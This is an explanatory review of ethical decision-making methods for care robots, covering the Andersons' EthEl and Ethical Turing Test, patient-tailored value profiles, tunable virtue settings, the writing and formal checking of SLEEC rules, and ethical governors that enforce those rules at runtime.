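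Anderson and Anderson also imagine a more capable EthEl, a robot that helps staff in an assisted living facility. It charges in a corner until its batteries are full enough that helping the residents outweighs maintaining itself, then goes round the room offering help. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, EthEl interrupts its round to find one. It then reminds a man to take medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, which EthEl accepts because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. When EthEl reminds him again, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, according to his doctor. He ignores the reminder, so EthEl explains the danger, and when he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse. With its batteries low, it then returns to its corner.

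EthEl re-sorts its whole list of actions each time something changes, so the man gets a different response to his second refusal, when the expected harm has grown. Because the ethical principle ranks every action, it governs even the decision to fetch a book. Many safety systems only veto bad actions, and a robot that relied on one alone could do nothing all day without breaking a rule.

The Andersons have put a prototype of the method on Nao, a commercial humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. They believed that it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six possible actions and seven duties: to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm, do good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent immobility. The robot sets the scores from ten yes-or-no perceptions,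 including whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a reminder, and whether the patient has refused medication or ignored a warning. In one example from Anderson and colleagues, the scores are as follows, with 0 for every action on the three duties that the table leaves out:

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
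| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle ranks giving the promised reminder first. Simple addition would score charging, reminding and seeking a task at −1 each, so the robot could just as well have gone to charge.

The scores are a weak point because somebody has to decide that notifying a nurse reduces the patient's autonomy by two degrees and a warning by only one, and the robot has to perceive correctly that the patient has refused. Even a perfect principle would give bad results if the robot mistook "in a minute" for a refusal. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the method running on both a simulated and a real robot.

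### The Ethical Turing Test

To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons compared them with the opinions of ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. In the 2014 paper, they report asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, attempts to change a patient's mind about treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take control from the driver.

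The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All of them agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, which it fits by design. Agreement on those cases shows that other ethicists share the verdicts used to build the program, but not that it can handle new cases. One of the five ethicists had also worked on the project and agreed with every answer. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. One of the others disagreed on seven of 28 questions. Since each dilemma in GenEth has two possible actions, guessing would match about half the time.

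The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the decision. Anderson and Anderson respond that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they expect people to agree more easily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another. Their rule of keeping machines out of contested decisions is sensible, but it excludes a good deal of care. A robot that reminds people to take medicine will meet patients who refuse for serious reasons, and it cannot always tell in advance who they will be.

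A newer kind of test asks people which answers they prefer. In one by Eyal Aharoni, reported by SciTechDaily, most people preferred an AI's answer to a moral question over another person's. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, participants rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy without knowing their source. But people can prefer an answer because it is well written, so their preference is weaker evidence of good judgment than agreement with ethicists on a specific case. Neither test involves a patient affected by the decision.

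### Letting each patient set the order

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists should be deciding these cases. Following the philosopher John Rawls, she argues that reasonable people can weigh the same moral considerations differently, and that people therefore have a right to make their own moral decisions. This right is especially strong when a decision mainly affects the patient. Experts who settle what matters to a patient without asking her are being paternalistic, meaning that they override her choices for her own good. The Andersons have since tried to take public opinion into account, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds the majority's view to the experts'. A patient who cares much more about privacy than most people do would still have a robot that follows other people's priorities.

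In *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) propose a robot that adjusts to each patient while it is in use. Designers should permanently build in *intrinsic* values, which are the goals of care, such as hygiene, safety and privacy during a bath. *Extrinsic* values describe how the patient wants those goals met, for example with more independence, company or quiet. The robot ranks each patient's extrinsic values by priority and considers the highest ones first when choosing an action. It might therefore chat throughout a bath with a resident who values company, but stay silent with one who prefers quiet.

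The robot would keep the list up to date by asking the patient or a guardian, listening to what they say about the patient's values, consulting other carers and checking its interpretation. Designers would still decide some things, such as how fast a robotic arm may move.

Following the patient's list seems a good way to handle manners and routines, and it would suit the two nursing-home residents who disagreed about whether the robot could enter after a knock. It helps less in the hardest cases. Poulsen and Burmeister count both safety and freedom as intrinsic values, so the robot cannot use the list to decide what to do when a man with dementia heads for the front door at two in the morning. A strict order of priorities is also crude, because a resident who puts quiet above company may still want to talk on the day her sister dies.

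Poulsen and Burmeister think the robot would need a form of "computational consciousness" to understand a patient's situation. They worry that a robot without it might take "good care" to mean avoiding harm, and confine patients to bed to prevent falls. The danger is real, but consciousness seems an odd remedy. A fixed rule against confining people would address this particular mistake, and software can keep an ordered list of rules without being conscious.

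They describe their framework as "purely theoretical". In 2017 they showed a design for a medicine-delivery robot to a nurse, a roboticist, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. After this expert stage, they removed the robot's direct attempts to persuade patients to take their medicine, then ran an online survey using similar scenarios. Survey participants were willing to trust the robot's decisions only when they knew what those decisions were. The study collected opinions about an imagined robot, so it cannot show how patients would respond to a real one.

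### A robot that learns the patient's moral outlook

Misselhorn proposes a "moral avatar", a care robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. Its designers would start with a framework of values that matter in care, which she bases on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach. This approach lists what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the freedom to form their own idea of a good life. The designers would then make the list more specific through interviews or focus groups with people who need care.

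The robot would then present its user with situations in which these values conflict, and ask, for example, how soon it should step in if she has not moved for a while and whether it should constantly send her medical data to a hospital. A woman who worries about her health might want the robot to step in early and send the data constantly, while another might find the checks annoying and prefer to keep the robot off the internet. The robot would infer a profile from the user's answers and apply it to new situations. It would keep revising the profile as she comments on its decisions, and she could overrule the robot at any time.

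The main advantage is that the robot could respond differently to two patients who refuse the same tablet, for reasons that each patient accepts. Misselhorn suggests that such a robot might protect a patient's autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own values. She also considers a remote-controlled robot, which would leave the user with more control but could not remind them to take a tablet they had forgotten.

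The robot's profile of its user could still be wrong. Someone who says in a training session that she values her independence above her health may feel differently after a fall in the bathroom. She can overrule the robot only while she is awake and able to do so, but Misselhorn wants the avatar to decide mainly when the user cannot decide for herself, which makes mistakes in the profile more serious.

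Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but mentally able to make basic decisions about their lives. This excludes many residents with dementia, whose care presents some of the hardest problems. The proposal also doesn't settle what should happen if a user develops dementia after five years with the robot. The user's old profile might be the best evidence of what she values, or it might hold her to values she no longer has. Misselhorn reports no trial of the avatar.

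### Tuning the robot's character

A care home may not want to train a separate moral profile for every resident. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues propose a robot that can draw on one of several moral theories or on ordinary people's opinions. In their example, a Nao robot watches an older person practise sorting pills and must choose between honest feedback and false encouragement. The researchers surveyed 100 members of the public and got 22 usable responses from ethics experts. The robot looks up how the respondents judged a similar situation, then chooses at random, with the odds based on their answers.

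The lottery lets Chen and colleagues avoid picking a single correct theory, but it is hard to defend. A person who makes the same mistake two days in a row could be told the truth one day and a lie the next, and a lie about pills could harm them. Chen and colleagues planned studies with human participants but had not yet run them.

Another approach draws on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and holds that people learn to act well by observing others who do. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) applies this to a robot whose "character" consists of three adjustable settings: how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours her wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. The robot has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder to take her medicine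 but does not take it. It may break a rule only if similar cases judged by an experienced care practitioner support the exception and the exception fits the robot's settings.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters on a simulated resident who kept postponing or acknowledging reminders but never took her medicine. The robot could remind her again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. When the medicine was a painkiller and she had missed no earlier doses, a robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk reminded her a few times and then only recorded the missed dose, while one that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker. When it was insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as she acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the dose.

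The strangest result came from the robot that was set to give autonomy high priority and tolerate very little risk. Recording the missed painkiller and doing nothing more was too risky under those settings, so the robot kept reminding the patient. The constant reminders would be miserable for someone whose autonomy the robot was supposed to respect. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this behaviour is not ideal but point out that it is predictable.

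Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and only one of their 48 ratings was below 3. That rating went to a robot with moderate settings, which pestered the resident about a painkiller after two earlier missed doses. The same ethicist gave the very cautious robot a 3 for identical behaviour. The ethicists were told to consider each robot's character, so their ratings partly measure whether the robot acted in character, which it can do while treating a patient badly.

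The robot is easy to tune, and staff can understand the settings. The risk is that a busy home will choose whichever character makes the least work for staff, and the resident may never find out that there was a choice. The settings are also too coarse for some reasonable policies. For example, a doctor might want the robot to raise the alarm immediately over a particular patient's missed painkiller but only record a missed blood-pressure tablet after several reminders, and no combination of settings allows this. Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the system and do not intend it for real-world use, and no patient has taken part in testing it.

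## How are ethical rules for a care robot written and checked for conflicts?

A doctor who wants an immediate alarm for one patient's missed painkiller, but only a note for a missed blood-pressure tablet, could write two rules. SLEEC rules follow roughly this idea, stating what a robot should do when something happens and listing the exceptions. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norm that the rules should cover. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for deriving them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in a longer process that runs from listing what the robot can do to approving or cancelling it.

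In this approach, people write every rule in something close to ordinary English, and software then checks the rules for mistakes. The writers should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In the Andersons' GenEth, by contrast, a program works out the principle from ethicists' verdicts.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It has arms, cameras, a speaker, voice recognition and a touch screen. It can open and close the curtains, read the person's smartwatch and contact a support team by voice or video.

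Townsend and colleagues first choose the principles, starting from Ross's seven duties and adding others, such as autonomy and privacy, from medical ethics, law, professional codes and local custom. They do not rank the principles in advance, because they think each one's importance depends on the situation.

The principle "respect autonomy" is not much use to a programmer because no sensor detects autonomy. The group therefore looks for an observable stand-in, which the papers call a proxy. One proxy for autonomy is assent. The group then looks for a capability that connects the proxy to the robot, in this case voice recognition, because the person can say yes or no. It can then write a rule that the robot must not dress a person who refuses help with dressing.

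Each step in writing the rules loses some of the original principle's meaning. A woman may say yes to everything because she is afraid of being a nuisance, so her assent is weak evidence that she is running her own life. She may also refuse by pulling her arm away, which voice recognition will miss. Townsend and colleagues accept that a few rules about privacy, for example, will not cover everything privacy involves.

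Capabilities can also create the need for rules. Calinescu and colleagues point out that installing a camera to detect falls raises the question of privacy, and that a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should be able to call for help. The group may therefore have to add or remove a capability before finishing the rules. For instance, replacing a camera with an infrared motion sensor might make several privacy rules unnecessary.

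The group then takes each draft rule and asks what could go wrong if the robot followed it. If two principles conflict, the group decides which matters more in that situation and writes an exception clause. The new version may cause a new problem, so the group checks the revised rule again.

### Opening the curtains

Suppose the person asks the robot to open the curtains. The draft rule is that the robot opens them, which respects her autonomy, but she may have no clothes on. Townsend and colleagues add two exception clauses:

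| Clause | What the robot does | Better for | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she asks for the curtains to be opened | Opens them | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Unless she is undressed | Keeps them closed and tells her why | Privacy, explanation | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless she is highly distressed | Opens them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

The group included the second exception because refusing might upset her badly, which it judges to be a worse harm than the loss of privacy. Other exceptions are possible, such as letting the robot open the curtains at night when the lights are off and nobody can see in. A companion rule requires the robot to close the curtains before it dresses her, unless she lives on the third floor or above.

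The first exception is hard to defend when the person is of sound mind. The privacy at stake is her own, and a human carer would probably ask, "You're not dressed yet, shall I open them anyway?" and then do as she asked. The second exception makes this worse in one way, because the robot gives in only when she gets very upset, which teaches her to get upset. An exception for a person who confirms the request would solve both problems.

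*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on making a working robot follow such rules, describes exception clauses as a way to give a principle more or less weight depending on context.

### What "unless" means

A computer cannot check the rules until their meaning is exact. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a small formal language for writing them precisely. Each rule begins with an event, which happens at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm going off. It can also refer to measures, which the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the person is dressed. The word "within" sets a deadline, "otherwise" introduces a fallback if the robot misses it, and "unless" introduces an exception. The lawyers, ethicists,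 sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to a programmer's "if-then-else", particularly for rules with several exceptions.

The word "unless" is vaguer than it sounds. Most people would take "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" to mean that the curtains stay shut if she is undressed. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) argue that the sentence only suggests this. They compare it with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker could add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome. The original sentence therefore means that Ana attends if she is not in Rome, and leaves open whether she attends if she is.

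The group follows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in defining "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". Under this definition, a robot that opens the curtains while a woman is undressed has not broken the rule if the rule contains only "A unless B". To forbid this, the group has to add what the robot should do instead. The rule then takes the form "A unless B, in which case C", which means "if not B, then A; and if B, then C".

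Quine's definition makes "unless" equivalent to "or", so the two halves of a sentence can swap places. Strangely, "the robot opens the curtains unless she is undressed" then means the same as "she is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". This causes no problem in SLEEC rules because the "in which case" part fixes the order.

With two exceptions, the group also needs to know which one wins. Let C₀ be the request, C₁ "she is undressed" and C₂ "she is highly distressed", and let O₀, O₁ and O₂ be the three responses. Troquard and colleagues translate the rule into three statements:

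- If C₀ and not C₁, then O₀: she is dressed, so open the curtains.
- If C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁: she is undressed but not highly distressed, so keep them closed and explain.
- If C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂: she is undressed and highly distressed, so open them.

An exception therefore counts only if all the exceptions before it are also true. Other papers are less clear. Calinescu and colleagues give priority to the "outermost" exception, which suggests the last one written. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, write that the last exception whose condition holds takes priority, but their formula also requires all the earlier ones to hold. The two readings differ when the woman is distressed but fully dressed. In their version of the rule, the response to distress is to warn her and open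 the curtains. Under the written description, the robot would therefore warn her needlessly, whereas under the formula it would just open the curtains. This mistake is trivial, but a similar one in a rule about medicine might not be.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, prefer to drop "unless" because a chain of several "unless" clauses can mean different things depending on how one groups them. They replace it with a list that the robot reads from the top, stopping at the first true condition: if she is dressed, open the curtains; else if she is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them. This list gives the same result as the three statements above in every case.

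But the conditions have changed from "undressed" to "dressed" and from "highly distressed" to "not highly distressed". A programmer who only replaced each "unless" with "else if" would put the request at the top of the list, and the robot would open the curtains every time. Assadi and Inverardi's general pattern makes this mistake easy because it uses the same symbols for the conditions in both forms.

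Once the rules are written in logic, standard software can work out what the robot ought to do. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every possible set of rules. That is unlikely to matter for a care robot with a few dozen rules. A more practical problem is that their translation treats the duty to open the curtains and the duty to keep them closed as unrelated facts. The software will not detect the contradiction unless somebody explicitly states that the robot cannot do both.

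### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

The robot also has to judge whether a rule's conditions are true. "Highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, and "undressed" is only slightly clearer. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

The person chooses how much each item of clothing counts towards being dressed. In one example she gives a top 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, sleepwear 0.8, a dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1, and she counts as dressed if the total is 0.8 or more. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because the published algorithm counts equal scores only once. This is a flaw when different kinds of clothing have the same score. If she had given tops and trousers 0.5 each, the robot would score her at 0.5 in a blouse and trousers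 and treat her as undressed.

For distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading can fit the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to some degree (for age, "young", "middle-aged" and "old"). A set of rules assigns every combination of labels a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each rule then gets a weight equal to its worst-fitting reading, and the robot takes the weighted average:

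distress = sum of (level × weight) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose her readings fit one "medium" rule with a weight of 0.55 and one "high" rule with a weight of 0.45. Her distress score is then (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635, the same score Assadi and Inverardi use in their example. This exceeds their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

The method handles borderline readings more smoothly than a single cut-off for heart rate would. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so there is still a sharp cut-off, now at 0.6. The inputs are a bigger problem. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully "high" only above 180 beats a minute, which is about the maximum for that age. Someone crying quietly in bed would have a heart rate far below that, and a fever might make someone score as more distressed than she is. The robot can already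 explain why the curtains are closed, so it could also ask the person how she feels.

### Three rules for the ALMI robot

The ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) project built a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot has an arm on a mobile base. It helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if the user falls or there is a fire. The project chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

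Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules to show how easily a sensible set can go wrong:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is time for a meal | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is busy; then remind her later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exceptions |
| R3 | Someone is lying on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes |

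R1 comes from the duty to do good, since a person with memory problems may forget to eat. Its exception protects her from interruptions. R2 and R3 protect her from harm. The exception to R3 respects her autonomy, using her assent as a stand-in for it. That exception has a time limit because, in this language, a ban without one would stop the robot from ever calling again.

Each rule seems reasonable by itself. But suppose the user falls while she is cooking, does not want the robot to call anyone, and has left a pan on the stove:

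| Minute | What happens | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She falls and does not assent to a call | Does not apply yet | Bars calls until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm goes off | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still bars calls |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire passes | Broken if the robot has not called | Broken if the robot has called |
| 4 | The ban on calls ends | One minute too late | Allows calls again |

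The robot has to break one of the rules whatever it does. The same conflict occurs whenever the alarm goes off in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm goes off later, the ban ends before the deadline for the fire, and the robot can obey both rules.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban from four minutes to one. The robot then has at least a minute left to call, however soon the alarm follows the fall. This removes the contradiction, but the robot may still wait up to a minute during a fire because of a refusal that had nothing to do with the fire. Adding another exception to R3, for smoke, would avoid the delay.

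The second fault is worse because it affects the people who most need an ambulance. An unconscious person cannot assent, so under R3 the robot must not call for help for the first four minutes, and after that no rule requires it to. The exception was presumably meant for someone who refuses help, but "does not assent" also covers anyone who doesn't answer.

The repaired rule, R3', bars the call only if the person does not assent *and* is responsive:

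| The person on the floor | Under R3 | Under R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Assents to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Is responsive and does not assent | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Is unresponsive | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

This needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using the robot's perception software to check for a response. This is slightly difficult to implement because the rule language assumes that the robot can look up a measure instantly, while a person on the floor may need ten seconds to answer.

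R3' is clearly better than R3, but it still has gaps. A woman who has hit her head may be responsive and tell the robot to go away, yet lack the capacity to make that decision. The shorter ban also gives less protection to someone who is thinking clearly. After the first minute, R3' neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot could call an ambulance at minute two for a woman who has plainly refused it. If the group wants her refusal to count for longer than a minute, it needs another rule.

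### Two ways of checking a rule set

A person can compare R2 with R3 by hand. But the full ALMI rule set in one study has 39 rules, which form 741 pairs, and comparing rules in pairs does not reveal every fault.

The first method checks two rules at a time. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a notation for sequences of events, in which a special event marks each tick of the clock. A model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences, then looks for conflicts and redundancies. Two rules conflict if the robot cannot obey both in at least one situation. A rule is redundant if obeying the other always means obeying it too. This method finds the conflict between R2 and R3.

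The second method checks the whole set of rules at once. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the rules into logic and use a solver to check whether any course of events could satisfy them all. This matters when, for example, one rule bars calls from minute 0 to minute 2, another bars them from minute 2 to minute 4, and a third requires a call by minute 4. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

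| Fault | Meaning | Checking pairs | Checking the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot cannot obey the rules together | Yes, between two rules | Yes, including among three or more |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | Yes, between two rules | Yes, including among three or more |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot needs to do | No | Yes |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something the robot should not do | No | Yes |

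Redundancy is the least serious of these. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the person is underdressed. Two other rules require it to give a signal when the person asks, with the same exception, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. These two make the first rule unnecessary, but it would be needed again if the 20 minutes became 40. Removing the first rule saves the group from reviewing it, although someone who later changes the time limit may not remember why it was there.

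Rules can be consistent but too restrictive. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the person within 15 minutes of that call. It can obey both rules, but it must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if the carers want it to stay for at least half an hour. R3 has the same kind of fault, because it prevents the robot from helping an unconscious person.

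The rule about opening the curtains within 30 minutes is an example of insufficiency, because under it the robot checks whether she is dressed only when she asks. She could ask while dressed, start changing ten minutes later, and be undressed when the robot opens the curtains at minute 20, even though the robot followed the rule exactly. If the group tells the solver that the robot must never open the curtains while she is undressed, the solver will produce a sequence of events like this one, which shows the group what to fix.

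The solver can only check for dangers that someone has specified. It would not flag that R3' lets the robot call an ambulance against a woman's wishes at minute two unless the group had listed that as something to prevent. Checking the whole set of rules is more powerful than checking pairs, but it depends much more on which dangers the group thinks to list.

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a drone that treats diseased trees. Experts wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them by hand. The tool was then used to find and correct 62 problems, which is good evidence that careful people miss problems even when looking for them. The experts were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All eight were co-authors of the paper, but none had developed the method. No one took part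 as a patient or carer, so the study does not show whether patients could use the tool or would agree with the corrected rules. The method also misses some conflicts that arise only in particular sequences of events, so rules that pass the check may still conflict.

### When is a rule set complete enough?

No finite set of rules will cover everything that can happen in someone's home. Townsend and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They would not want to try anyway, because a rule with every possible exception would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They advise stopping when another round of revision would not make the group any more confident in the rule.

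This is a weak test, because a group can be confident about a case it has never thought of. The people who wrote R3 might well have stopped before anyone mentioned unconsciousness. Calinescu and colleagues say the field still needs formal criteria for when to stop. A more demanding test would be to run the rules on a care home's records of past incidents, and to stop only when a long series of new incidents leads to no new exceptions. The robot would also need a sensible default for cases nobody foresaw, such as asking a human.

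Sometimes the group will not get that far because its members disagree about what the robot should do. Townsend and colleagues do not expect more discussion to settle every disagreement. A rule may also need a capability that is too expensive or does not exist. For example, R3' would not work if the robot could not reliably distinguish an unconscious person from a quiet one. The group could remove the fall-detection function and keep the help with cooking, but a robot that loses enough functions is no longer worth having.

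Calinescu and colleagues would then cancel the robot, which they count as a positive outcome because it keeps a harmful machine out of people's homes and shows engineers and regulators what is missing. They are right that a review is of little use if it can only end in approval. But cancellation also harms people. A man who lives alone and falls in the kitchen may have nobody else to call for him, and he might be better off with a robot that follows R3' than with no robot. The group should compare the robot with the care he would really get without it, which will sometimes be much worse than the care he ought to get.

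## How can a robot be made to obey its ethical rules?

A care home could approve good rules and still get a robot that breaks them. Engineers can check the robot's design against the rules before anyone uses it, or add software that monitors the robot and corrects it while it works. Both methods are easier to apply to robots whose behaviour people have programmed step by step than to newer robots, whose behaviour comes from a language model or another system trained on data.

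### Checking the design before use

To check a design, engineers first draw it in RoboChart, a language for diagrams of a robot's possible states and the events that move it between them. Software translates the diagram into the clock-tick notation used for the rules. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events in which the robot would break a rule, and prints the sequence if it finds one.

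Calinescu and colleagues give an example using the ALMI home robot and its rule R3, which requires a call for help within four minutes of a fall if the person assents. They suppose that the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The checker finds this sequence:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before | It is time for a meal. The user is not busy, so the robot tells her and starts fetching the ingredients. |
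| 0 | The robot detects her on the floor but carries on fetching. |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients. |
| 5 | It establishes that she assents, and calls for help. |

The robot calls a minute too late because it spends three minutes on the ingredients and another two before calling. Neither delay would have broken the rule by itself. A demonstration could easily miss this fault, because the robot normally responds to a fall almost at once and fails only if she falls while it is busy.

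The check covers only what the rule requires. A robot that collected pasta for three minutes and then called immediately would pass, even though the woman on the floor might object to the delay.

Existing tools can generate the robot's program directly from a diagram that has passed, which leaves programmers fewer chances to introduce mistakes. But the guarantee depends on how well the diagram matches the real robot and home. If the diagram has no event for a wheel catching on a rug, the checker will not cover that case. Nallur similarly criticises researchers who used model checking to verify that an autonomous aircraft would choose the plan that raised the fewest ethical concerns. They assumed that the designers had foreseen the context in which the aircraft would fly, and conditions in a home are probably even harder to foresee.

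Calinescu and colleagues therefore also want the rules to run as guardrails inside the working robot. Their guardrail for the revised version of R3 blocks the call if the person does not assent, unless the smoke alarm goes off. This exception removes the delay during a fire. But their brief description of the guardrail omits the condition that the person must be responsive. The guardrail needs checking too, because a programmer who worked from that description alone would bring back R3's old fault with unconscious people.

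### An ethical governor for Parkinson's patients and their carers

Researchers often call software that can overrule a robot an ethical governor. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed one for armed military robots. It checked constraints drawn from international humanitarian law and could only grant or withhold permission to fire.

Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), adapted this governor for people in the early stages of Parkinson's disease. Patients can lose control of their facial muscles, which leaves them with a blank expression. Carers may then misread what they feel and treat them with less respect. The proposed robot sits in on their sessions as a mediator and steps in when somebody's dignity is at risk. A mediator needs more responses than a weapon lock does, so Shim and Arkin replaced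 the constraints with six if-then rules:

| Rule for the patient or session | What triggers the robot | Example of what the robot says |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient is much louder than usual for long enough | "Let's calm down now." |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words | "Let's calm down now." |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the carer, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | "Let's calm down now." |
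| No withdrawing | The patient stays silent for too long | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
| Stay until the end | The patient's seat is empty for too long | "Let's go back to together!" |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a risk listed for this patient | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

The software first turns sensor data into true or false statements. To detect yelling, it measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes, then checks whether the patient has been louder than that average by a set margin for a set time. A pressure sensor shows whether the patient is in the seat. The list of risks comes from the patient's medical history and the doctor's instructions.

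The software then compares these statements with the rules. If several rules apply, it puts safety first and chooses at random between rules of equal priority. It also picks a phrase and a gesture at random from a short list. The robot does not repeat an intervention that doesn't work.

Five of the six rules concern only the patient's behaviour, even though the original problem was that carers misread patients. A carer could shout at a patient without breaking any rule, unless the robot classed the shouting as a safety risk. The rule about staying in the therapy session is also hard to defend, since an adult of sound mind may walk out. Because Parkinson's often weakens the voice, the robot could also mistake a soft-spoken patient for a withdrawn one.

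An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot would not blame patients. According to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers then put the governor on a humanoid robot, recorded simulated sessions, and interviewed people aged 60 or older who had watched them. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports that there were four acted videos with a Nao robot, and that participants thought the safety intervention was the most appropriate. It also notes that the robot always spoke to the patient and never to the carer, and describes a subtler alternative in which the robot leaves the carer to put things right. Pettinati and Arkin's *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2018) presents a later model from the same laboratory that looks for problems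 in the relationship between patient and carer, which seems a better target.

### SLEEC@run.time and the rehabilitation robot

Shim and Arkin built their governor around one kind of conversation. SLEEC@run.time, a system presented in April 2026 in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, is more general. It can enforce different sets of SLEEC rules without replacing the robot's own planning software. It has three main parts:

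- The monitor collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26 °C or above counts as too warm.
- The enforcer runs the rules and works out what the robot must do.
- The executor translates the result into tasks, such as showing a question on a screen, and passes them to the robot.

The new tasks override whatever the robot had planned, but only once it can safely change its behaviour. A care robot that is lowering somebody into a chair, for example, should not stop halfway to close the curtains.

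The researchers designed a scenario in which a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. The robot guides their exercises, brings their meals, and receives their heart rate, activity and glucose data from a smartwatch. Its nine rules cover matters such as when to close the door for privacy, who may see medical data, and whether to wake a patient for a meal.

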